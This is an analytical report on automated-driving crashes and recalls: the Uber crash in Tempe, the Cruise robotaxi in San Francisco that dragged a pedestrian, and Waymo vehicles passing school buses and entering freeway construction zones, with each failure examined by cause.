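The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. According to a video service's records, her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same section of road. In the last minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The final glance began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

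An attentive operator could probably have prevented the collision. The dashboard video shows Herzberg only in the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the site at night found that visibility was much better than it appears in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the same car at 5 miles per hour could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet. The test was generous because the officer was driving slowly and knew what to look for. Before the collision, the car was also coming out of a curve, where drivers tend to watch their own lane, so the NTSB assumed that an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until 3.9 seconds before impact.

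On that basis the board estimated that the operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Its calculation seems to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop from the time remaining before impact. This understates the time the operator had, because the car needs only about 21 metres to stop from 44 miles per hour at 0.92 g, and it covers that distance in just over a second at full speed.

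The operator's inattention was also foreseeable. The NTSB points to research showing that people monitor reliable automation poorly, and she had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber originally put two people in each car, one of them to note unusual events, but in the autumn of 2017 it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found that 18 operators had broken its phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Yet supervisors rarely reviewed video from the inward-facing cameras, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

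Volvo had equipped the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. Fortune reported that, according to the preliminary findings, Uber did this to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The NTSB later gave two technical reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module could not rank competing commands from the two systems.

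Volvo simulated how its system would have handled 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. The car would have missed her in 17 of the variations, because slowing down would have given her time to walk clear, and in the other three it would have hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

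Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed perfect sensors, which favours its product. But Thatcham Research, an independent British organisation, got similar results when it recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either stopped in time or slowed substantially. The NTSB concluded that in some respects the experimental system was worse at avoiding collisions than the production system it had replaced.

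The board traced these decisions to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also did the safety manager's job, without experience in safety management. The operator in the crash never took a drug test, although company policy required one before employment and after a crash. Uber had a technical or operational reason for removing each safeguard, but nobody was responsible for assessing the combined effect of the removals.

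The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The high level of methamphetamine in her blood may have affected her crossing. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil case out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

The operator's distraction does not change the classification of the perception failure, because it explains why nobody corrected the software's mistake but not why the software made it.

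### Uber's changes and the re-simulation

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018. By then it had changed most of the rules described above. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber had removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed and allowed emergency braking to soften an unavoidable impact. It had also moved its own radars to another frequency and now left Volvo's warning and braking systems on. Uber put a second person back in the car, and a camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds.

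Uber also narrowed the domain to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a maximum speed of 25 miles per hour. With the new jerk limit, a car at that speed can stop in about 11 metres, the distance it covers in one second, so it could have avoided a pedestrian it recognised only 1.2 seconds ahead. A lower speed limit thus protects people from late recognition without improving perception. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing action suppression, but only for driving at up to 25 miles per hour, so this does not show how the system would have behaved at the 45 it had been allowed in Tempe.

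The NTSB asked Uber whether its changes would have affected the crash. Uber ran a September 2018 version of the software on the events of that night and reported that the software correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. According to Uber, the software predicted that she would cross into the car's path and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, which prevented the collision. This is plausible, since stopping from 45 miles per hour within 80 metres requires ordinary braking of about 2.5 metres per second squared.

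The result suggests that Uber did not need better sensors to avoid this crash, but the strength of that evidence depends on how Uber ran the test, which the two NTSB reports describe differently. According to the automation report, Uber used the sensor data from the crash, which would mean the recording already contained the information needed to recognise Herzberg. According to the final report, Uber simulated the circumstances, including the surroundings and her known positions. A simulated scene might be cleaner than the real one, and would be weaker evidence about recognition.

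The test covers one crash, which Uber had six months to study before producing the software that passed. Passing this test does not show how the software would handle a person pushing a wheelchair or a cart. Uber also ran the test itself, and the NTSB reported the results without repeating the test.

The re-simulation also does not identify which change prevented the collision, because the new version contained all the changes described here and others. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, which opens with the Tempe crash. They point out that even a full record of labels, predictions and plans does not establish the cause. A wrong predicted path may come from an error in the prediction software or from a wrong label it received, and the planner may also have been unprepared for jaywalkers.

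Wan and colleagues' method reruns a simulated crash after replacing one component's output with the correct output, taken from the simulator. If the collision no longer happens, that component was responsible. The method identified the faulty component every time on a set of real bugs from open-source driving software. Wan and colleagues did not have Uber's software and did not run the method on the Tempe crash.

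For Tempe, one such run would give the old software a steady pedestrian label from the first lidar detection. The old rules would then have allowed it to predict a crossing from Herzberg's measured velocity, with about 100 metres left to act. Another run would keep the unstable labels but restore the tracking history. That result is harder to guess, because the software kept predicting a path in the left lane for the full second that the bicycle label held.

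## The Cruise crash in San Francisco: a tracked pedestrian lost after another car's impact

Five and a half years after the crash in which Uber's software never labelled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian, the software in a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco correctly labelled a woman as one and tracked her for 35 seconds. It lost her after a human driver in the next lane hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

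The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. It had no passengers or human operator when the crash happened at 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, near the corner of 5th and Market Streets. One failure came before the robotaxi hit the woman and another came after. The two had different causes and get different answers on the three-question test.

### The evidence and the declared domain

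Cruise (2024) released the main evidence in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides. The filing contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators, with an analysis of the crash by the engineering consultancy Exponent as an appendix. Exponent's engineers inspected the car and reviewed its recordings frame by frame. But they worked for Cruise and used data it supplied, and Cruise blacked out large parts of their text. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, objects that Cruise concealed even the number of cameras and notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman, who reconstructed the crash from the same filing, advises readers to assume that the filing shows Cruise in the best possible light.

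Cruise had declared a wide domain by the time of the crash. Its first permit for paid driverless rides covered only selected streets from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and excluded heavy rain, fog or smoke, hail, sleet and snow, according to the CPUC. On August 10, 2023, the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) extended paid rides to the whole city, at any hour and at up to 35 miles per hour. Seven weeks later, the robotaxi crashed on a city street with a limit of 25 miles per hour, having never exceeded 19.1 before the crash. Neither Exponent nor Koopman names the weather as a factor, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

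According to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, operators choose the area and conditions of their driverless permits in California. Rules proposed by the California DMV (2025) would also require a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the domain it has disclosed. This certification would have made no difference in the 5th Street crash, which happened inside the Cruise vehicle's declared domain.

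### From the crosswalk to the robotaxi's lane

The robotaxi was waiting at a red light on the north side of Market Street, in the right-hand of two lanes, with a human-driven Nissan Sentra on its left. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated across the junction towards the crosswalk on the far side, and the woman walked into that crosswalk against the pedestrian signal.

She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, with oncoming traffic ahead of her. The video shows her waving or signalling, possibly to the oncoming drivers, and she did not appear to look towards the Nissan. The Nissan hit her without braking and carried her on its bonnet and roof while it swerved left over the centre line and back to the right. She then fell off into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The police cited both the driver and the pedestrian, and concluded the driver was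 most at fault.

The times below count from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Lidar detects the woman, and the software labels her a pedestrian | Slowing for the red light |
| −7.9 | She steps into the far crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision | About 15 mph |
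| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | Tracking becomes intermittent | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi is 6.6 m short of the point of contact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.3 | The software labels her correctly for the last time | About 19 mph |
| −0.25 | The software sends steering and braking commands | 19.1 mph |
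| 0 | The front bumper touches her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 to 8.8 | It pulls forward about 20 feet with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |

### Two predicted paths that met

At 7.7 seconds before contact, Cruise's learned path model predicted that the woman would cross the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi kept accelerating because its planner calculated that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. She did clear it, about two and a half seconds before the car got there.

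About 4.8 seconds before contact, the predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan pointed to a collision. The planner checked each path for conflicts with the robotaxi's route and found none. It had no step that compared other people's paths with each other, so the system "did not consider the potential of a collision" between the two, as Exponent put it. The robotaxi kept slightly further right in its lane for about 0.3 seconds, which Koopman thinks was possibly because of the pedestrian, but otherwise continued as planned.

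A designer might have had good reasons to leave out such a step. In a city centre, the predicted paths of other road users constantly conflict, and somebody nearly always brakes. When nobody does, the outcome is hard to calculate. Where this woman landed depended on the Nissan's swerve to the left and back, which its driver began only after hitting her. Cruise's staff relied on this argument in internal discussions afterwards. They commented that nobody could reasonably expect the other car to hit the pedestrian and then flip her into the robotaxi's lane, and called the scenario an "insane hypothetical".

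Koopman replies that a car does not need to foresee the exact outcome to treat a situation as dangerous. If the woman had noticed the Nissan, she might have run back across the robotaxi's lane to the pavement. It is ordinary for a pedestrian caught between two lanes of moving traffic to turn back, and preparing for that would have required the same response, which was to slow down or at least stop speeding up.

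Koopman also objects to the robotaxi's earlier behavior. Its speed more than doubled in the 2.6 seconds that the woman was in its lane. California's vehicle code requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed, and Koopman concludes that the car potentially broke that rule. That conclusion is arguable, since the same sentence of the code also allows "any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian. His practical point is stronger, because a car that accelerates towards someone has less time to react if something unexpected happens.

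The robotaxi would probably have avoided the collision if it had held its speed at 13.5 miles per hour after the pedestrian left its lane, even without better tracking or a prediction of where she would fall. By a rough estimate, which assumes that its actual speed rose evenly between the recorded values, it would have been about 13 metres from the point of contact when she landed, twice the actual distance. If the software had then taken the same 0.53 seconds to send a braking command, the car would have stopped with several metres to spare.

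### How the software lost her

Tracking became unreliable within a second of the Nissan's impact. Cruise has redacted most of Exponent's detailed explanation, but the recorded speeds suggest a reason. A tracker predicts an object's next position from its last known velocity. The woman was moving at 2.6 miles per hour, so the predicted movement would have been about 12 centimetres in a tenth of a second. On the bonnet of a car doing 21.7 miles per hour, she moved nearly a metre in that time. Her outline also changed from an upright figure to a tumbling one that partly merged with the car. Either change can make it hard to match a new detection with an existing track.

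The software still detected an unidentified object in the lane, then registered the space in front of the car as occupied, which triggered the braking. Cruise had designed it to treat any unidentified object that was not a vehicle as a possible human when responding to a collision. Koopman counts the reaction to an unlabelled obstacle among the things that went right, and it compares well with Uber's rule of assuming that objects labelled "other" were stationary.

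The software did not, however, retain the information that a person it had tracked for half a minute had been hit a few metres away and must still be close. Koopman considers it inappropriate to drop such a person from the car's model of its surroundings. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions when it gave her a new label, whereas here the software lost the pedestrian's current position, at the point when it was most important for the planner to allow for her being anywhere nearby.

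### Whether the robotaxi or a human could have stopped

In a blog post published with the two reports, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the woman. In its recall filing, the company said that the car had "braked aggressively". The car's recorded speed fell by half a mile per hour before contact. Koopman points out that it braked harder than 0.5 g only after contact.

Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been just in time to avoid the woman. Full braking at about 0.9 g from 18.4 miles per hour takes just under 4 metres, which leaves about a third of a second for the brakes to respond. But she landed at that same moment, so the software would have had no time to detect her there. If the command had come 0.5 seconds before contact, the car would still have hit her at roughly 15 miles per hour. The collision was therefore close to unavoidable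 for a system that reacted only once she was in its lane.

A robotaxi that reacted to the Nissan's impact could easily have avoided hitting the pedestrian. At the moment of that impact, the Cruise car was about 23 metres from the point where it later hit her. Even if the software had needed half a second to respond and the brakes another third of a second, gentle braking at a steady 1.8 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in time. Exponent's summary states that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures.

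Exponent's comparison with human drivers assumes that a driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. Because the total exceeds the 2.9 seconds available after the Nissan's impact, Exponent concludes that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Adding the two times slightly understates the driver's chances, because a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed. A driver who started braking within about 2.3 seconds of the impact would have stopped in time, so the quickest drivers in Exponent's range would have avoided her. Many would not have, and Exponent adds that glare, the windscreen pillar or surprise could have kept some from noticing the impact at all.

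Koopman objects that the standard of comparison keeps changing. The analysis treats the robotaxi as confident enough to accelerate towards a pedestrian, then uses the limits of human reaction time to excuse it. Driverless car companies commonly argue that their sensors see in all directions and their computers react faster than people. Both advantages applied here, since the cameras had the Nissan's impact in view and glare does not slow a lidar, yet the car used none of the two seconds it had before the pedestrian landed.

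### Why the software recorded a side impact

Cruise's cars had a separate subsystem for responding to crashes. When sensors registered contact, it estimated the likelihood of injury based on the type of object and the side of the car that was hit, and then chose how to stop. For a frontal collision with a person, it chose an emergency stop, in which the car stays where it is. For a side collision that it classified as less severe, it chose an "outermost lane stop", in which the car first moves to the edge of the road.

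The subsystem worked out which side of the car had been hit from the object's tracked position just before contact, a method that works as long as the track is good. The woman was lying face down close to the bumper, where the car's body blocked the lidar's view of all but one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The last available track therefore put her beside the car, and the subsystem recorded a side impact although the front bumper had hit her.

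The response depended on the object's estimated position, which was wrong. According to Exponent, the incorrect label did not contribute to the error, because the subsystem treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person and would have made the same choice with the correct label.

The robotaxi still braked to a stop, 1.78 seconds after contact. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off again to find the edge of the road, although it was already there, in the right-hand lane beside a bicycle lane separated from traffic by plastic posts. Cruise's *semantic map*, which records what each part of the road is for, had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the place as a stopping point.

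Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Judging from Exponent's description, the woman would not have been dragged without both errors. An emergency stop would have kept the car in place regardless of the map, and with a correct map the outermost lane stop would have ended where the car already stood. Koopman adds that map errors are inevitable and that a system has to be safe despite them.

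### What stopped the car after 20 feet

There is no evidence in the rest of the sequence that the software recognised a person under the car. The wide-angle camera on the left side captured her feet and lower legs from contact until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. At 3.8 seconds the traction control intervened because her body was resisting the car's motion.

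At 5.8 seconds, the accumulated difference between the left rear wheel's rotation and that of the other wheels was large enough that the car entered a degraded state, a mode in which it treats part of its equipment as failed. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor because one wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg. This false diagnosis made the car stop. Its programming allowed it to travel up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop, so the error may have spared her a further 80 feet of being dragged.

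Exponent describes the degraded state as causing an immediate stop. Koopman points out that the car took three more seconds to stop from under 8 miles per hour, and that Cruise itself describes a car in such a state as slowing gradually. A car that had detected a person underneath could have stopped from that speed in about half a second.

### Pulling over as a safety measure

Cruise intended the manoeuvre to achieve a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. Any stable stop counts as a minimal risk condition, so the robotaxi would have achieved one by staying where it first stopped. Koopman argues that the term is misleading, because a minimal risk condition only reduces the risk of a further crash and isn't necessarily the least dangerous option available. A car stopped in the middle of the road may be a hazard to traffic, but any movement is far worse when someone is underneath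 it.

Cruise had reasons to move its cars out of the way. San Francisco opposed the wider permit partly because robotaxis kept stopping in traffic. The city had records of 92 unplanned stops reported through emergency calls between late May and the end of December 2022, most of them involving Cruise cars. Some had blocked buses and trams, and once a Cruise car obstructed a fire engine on its way to an emergency. Koopman suspects that this criticism helped shape a design that moved the car as soon as possible. Keeping every car in place after every scrape would have blocked more streets and, on fast roads, exposed people to rear-end collisions.

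These reasons justify pulling over within a minute or so but do not require doing it within a twentieth of a second. Koopman proposes that a car that has hit something should wait briefly for a remote assistant, and should not move until the software knows where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone under the car. According to his timeline, Cruise's remote staff were connected to the car within about five seconds of contact, when it was already moving. One of them later described seeing and hearing bumps, although Quinn Emanuel could not interview the operators to confirm this.

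Waiting would have helped only if the staff had used the time well. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team rated it a "Sev-1", its category for minor collisions. By then, according to Luu's timeline, firefighters had been using heavy rescue tools for nine minutes to free the woman.

Koopman also argues that Cruise removed the human supervisors from its cars too soon, and that one could have slowed the car when the situation began to look dangerous. A supervisor can't be relied on to do this, since the one in the Tempe car was looking down. The case for a supervisor is stronger after a collision, because even a distracted person notices when the car has run somebody over. Exponent agrees with Koopman that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

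### The test applied to each failure

The first two questions have the same answers for both failures. Cruise had declared a domain, regulators had approved it, and the place, hour and speed were all within it, so neither failure was a domain violation. The third question, whether Cruise knew or could easily have known of the weakness, needs a separate answer for each failure.

#### Before contact

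The software's loss of the woman after the Nissan hit her is a strong candidate for in-domain novelty. A body tumbling over a car's roof and falling into the next lane would be very rare in any training data, and few test plans would include it. This event belongs to *z* in the earlier notation, and excluding it from the domain would have helped no more than excluding mid-block pedestrians.

The planner's failure to respond to the danger in the next lane is different, because Cruise's engineers designed the planner and could easily have known that it did not react to a likely collision between other road users, or to one that had just happened beside the car. Such collisions are routine in city driving, and a company can simulate one to test a planner's reaction without knowing where the victim will land. That makes the planner's behaviour a known limitation. It also matters more, because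 a planner that had braked when the Nissan hit the woman would not have needed to track her through the air.

The day after the crash, Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, called it an extremely rare event and an "edge case." The exact sequence was rare, but the robotaxi could have responded to a much more common situation, a pedestrian stranded between lanes with a car heading toward her.

#### After contact

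The pull-over was a known limitation, although the events that led to it were unusual. A collision only had to leave a person low on the ground in front of the car to cause this failure. A person can also end up there without another vehicle being involved, by tripping, falling off a bicycle or collapsing in the road. The lidar's blind area near the bumper follows from the shape of the car, so Cruise could measure it in a workshop, and it could push a dummy under a car on a test track. The wrong label for the lane edge was a data error on a street that looked the same every day.

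Although ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the problem, the test is what a developer could have found by looking. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this subsystem once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven just over 5 million, so on those figures it had between about a 5 and 40 percent chance of encountering the problem even once. After the crash, Cruise reviewed its old driving data and ran simulations, and it reached its findings in about three weeks.

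By this estimate, if all 950 recalled systems had each driven 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have had such a collision between once every two years and nearly five times a year.

On October 3, the day after the crash, Cruise engineers told senior managers that the car had dragged the woman. They asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve the detection of people close to a car or underneath it. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet. The cars kept driving without human supervisors for another three weeks, in the same declared domain and with the same software response to a person on the ground.

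### The recall and how the case ended

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on October 26 and filed a recall of 950 systems on November 2 to update their collision subsystem. Cruise said a car with the new software would have stayed stopped after the October 2 crash. It installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to do the same for the rest before they drove without supervision again. Cruise tested the update itself, as Uber had done with its own, and NHTSA repeated the company's statement without reporting a test of its own.

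The update dealt only with the failure after contact. The recall did not change how the planner treated a collision in the next lane or describe that behaviour as a defect.

On the morning after the crash, Cruise told journalists that the car had stopped immediately, and it did not correct this after more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging. In meetings with regulators, its staff did not mention the dragging aloud, though they played, or tried to play, a video of it over a poor internet connection. The California DMV concluded that Cruise had failed to disclose the manoeuvre and suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. The chief executive and several other senior managers left, and Cruise dismissed about a quarter of its staff. It had ceased operations by January 2025.

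NHTSA opened an investigation on October 16, 2023, into whether Cruise's cars were "exercising appropriate caution around pedestrians in the roadway". Cruise sent the agency 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision and three an injury, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the person. NHTSA closed the case on January 14, 2025, because the recall had addressed the cars' behaviour after a collision and Cruise software was no longer driving on public roads (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The agency did not decide whether the cars had been cautious enough before collisions.

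## School buses, road works and emergency scenes: objects seen but their meaning missed

Cruise's software lost track of a person, but a driverless car can also detect and track everything around it and still act wrongly because its software misjudges what the scene requires. A driver may carefully pass a bus parked at the kerb but must stop for the same bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is extended, even though its shape, position and speed are the same.

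Several errors can make an automated car drive past a stopped school bus. The perception software may miss the bus's lights or stop sign, or the developer may never have given the software the rule that goes with them. The planner may have the rule but give another goal priority. A remote assistant may also give a wrong answer when the car sends a question. These errors look the same to a bystander, so telling them apart requires the car's records, and only some of Waymo's are public.

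### Atlanta, September 22, 2025

The stop sign on an American school bus, called the stop arm, swings out from the driver's side. Many buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar that swings forward from the front bumper so that children walk well clear of the bus.

In Atlanta, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street at right angles to a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing and both arms out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered briefly right to clear the bus's front corner and turned left across the front of the bus, past the crossing arm and near the students getting off. It then drove down the whole left side of the bus, past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25013, on October 17 after seeing a media report. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and the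 agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The bus would have hidden its stop arm from a car on the other side. But school buses also flash red lights at the front, and the car drove across the front of the bus, so its cameras should have captured those lights and the crossing arm before it turned down the bus's left side. A human driver who could see neither would still have taken the children stepping off the bus as a sign to stop.

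### The August software release

Waymo described a different cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed on December 10, 2025. The software included a feature meant to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as city buses and school buses. On August 20, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September much of the fleet was running it. From then on, a car that had stopped or slowed for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

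On this account, perception worked, since the car was already yielding to the bus and had a rule about school buses. The software wrongly predicted that the bus, which had its stop arm out, was waiting for the car to move, and the planner then ranked getting out of the way above staying put. The priority feature predated the August release and had caused no harm of this kind until the new predictions triggered it.

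Waymo's remedy changed the ranking so that the software no longer puts clearing the road ahead of staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. The recall notice also mentions other school bus improvements but doesn't describe them. The software can apply the new ranking only if it recognises that the lights are flashing or the arm is out.

The Atlanta incident does not fit this cause well. If the signals were out of view, as Waymo said, the car was not yielding to an active school bus when it moved off. Waymo dates the first known case of the recalled behaviour to the same day, September 22, but says that the car slowed to 5 miles per hour and that its own monitoring found the case. NHTSA describes a car that stopped, in an incident it learned about from the media. The two accounts could describe the same incident or different ones.

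Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On October 30 an internal safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it between November 5 and 17. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the behaviour and no collisions. The installation ended eight weeks after the first known case. At the rate NHTSA gave, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in that time.

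### Violations in Austin before and after the fix

Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, record vehicles that pass an extended stop arm. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated November 20, lawyers for the Austin Independent School District counted 19 such violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Hoodline (2025) dates the clips to between August 19 and November 14. In one, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

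Waymo said its cars had "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle", as quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. That could be true even if a child had just stepped out of the car's lane. But the law requires drivers to stay stopped while the bus's signals are on, partly because another child may follow.

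Five of the 19 violations came after November 5, when Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place. They are weak evidence that the correction failed, because Waymo was still installing it until November 17 and the cars involved may not have had it yet. A violation on December 1 is stronger evidence, because the whole fleet had the update by then and the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

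By mid-January 2026 the district's count had reached 24 according to School Transportation News, or 23 according to Education Week (2026). If the additional four or five all came after November 17, and the schools were on holiday for about three weeks of that time, the rate was a little under one per week of school. At the old rate, the district would have recorded about eight over the same period. The fix may have helped, but with numbers this small the drop could also be chance.

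The counts also suggest more than one cause. Waymo tied only 12 citations across all its cities to the recalled behaviour, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by mid-November. Some of those violations may not have led to citations, or Waymo may have attributed them to something else. Education Week reported nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, and the August release cannot have caused any that came before it. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that Waymo and the district had met to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. They would have had little reason to do so if the only fault lay in how the planner ranked its aims.

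### The remote assistant's answer on January 12

The best-documented incident after the fix involved a person as well as software. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a school bus picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, on a dry road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour. The westbound bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The road had no divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop.

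An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and while it waited, another car went by in the eastbound lane next to it. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

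The planner correctly stopped and waited for an answer. The question shows that, even in daylight and clear weather, the software had detected what might be a school bus but could not confirm that its signals were on. The agent then gave a definite but wrong answer. Four cars had passed the bus by the time the agent replied, which may have made the scene look inactive, but the NTSB has not said what the agent could see.

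In SAE International's example, a remote assistant helps a car that is being too cautious about an empty bag in the road. A remote assistant can also override caution that was correct. The car could have waited until both the agent and its own cameras indicated that the bus's signals were off. Under that rule, it would stay stuck behind a broken-down bus whose lights were stuck on, which is the sort of case where remote assistance is useful. At an ordinary stop, though, the bus leaves within a minute or two and the car no longer needs an answer.

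In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on December 3, NHTSA asked for most of what an outsider would need to sort these incidents by cause: how the software detects and classifies stopped school buses, what criteria the software or a remote assistant uses to decide that a car may proceed, how often the cars had encountered a stopped bus, and what decision led to each violation.

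### Recall query RQ26006

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed that investigation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the remedy, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). It will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA withheld Waymo's count and the total as confidential.

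The violations clearly did not stop. It is harder to tell whether they became rarer, because NHTSA gave the share that happened after the fix, not how often they happened. The recalled software was on the road for about three months, and nearly a year had passed since the fix, so a bare majority after the fix would fit a much lower weekly rate, but a large majority would not. The comparison also depends on how far the fleet drove each week and how many school buses it met.

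Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026) also reported this statement in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Allowing for the summer holidays, that is about five months of school. If the statement is right, the later incidents were concentrated in the first four months or so after the remedy, and something Waymo did afterwards worked better than the recall. But a citation requires a camera or an officer at the right place and an authority that pursues the matter, so a lack of citations does not establish that there were no violations.

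Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Austin's January count differs, and Education Week reported nine for Atlanta. Waymo can fairly note that people often break this rule too, since five of the six vehicles on East Oltorf Street had human drivers. Its safety board considered how often people pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall, but the recall notice does not include the figures.

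### Closed ramps and coned lanes

The second Waymo recall concerns freeways, which the company opened to riders only in November 2025, according to EVwire. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19 in Phoenix, in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving in the city until it had put in place what it called operational mitigations.

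On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for active construction. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Waymo stopped all freeway driving the next day. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* describes a rider who feared for their life and whom Waymo gave three free rides.

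Waymo attributed the fault to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone, according to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. These are quite different errors. A car that failed to recognise the zone made a perception error, or lacked the knowledge that a row of cones closes everything behind it. A car that recognised the zone but entered it to avoid something in its own lane made a planning error, much like the one near school buses. Waymo does not say how many of the 13 cases were of each kind.

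Even the Phoenix cases involve more than perception. A car can detect and even read a sign without connecting it to the ramp ahead. The closures were also planned, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars away without their reading any signs, which would not work for freshly placed cones.

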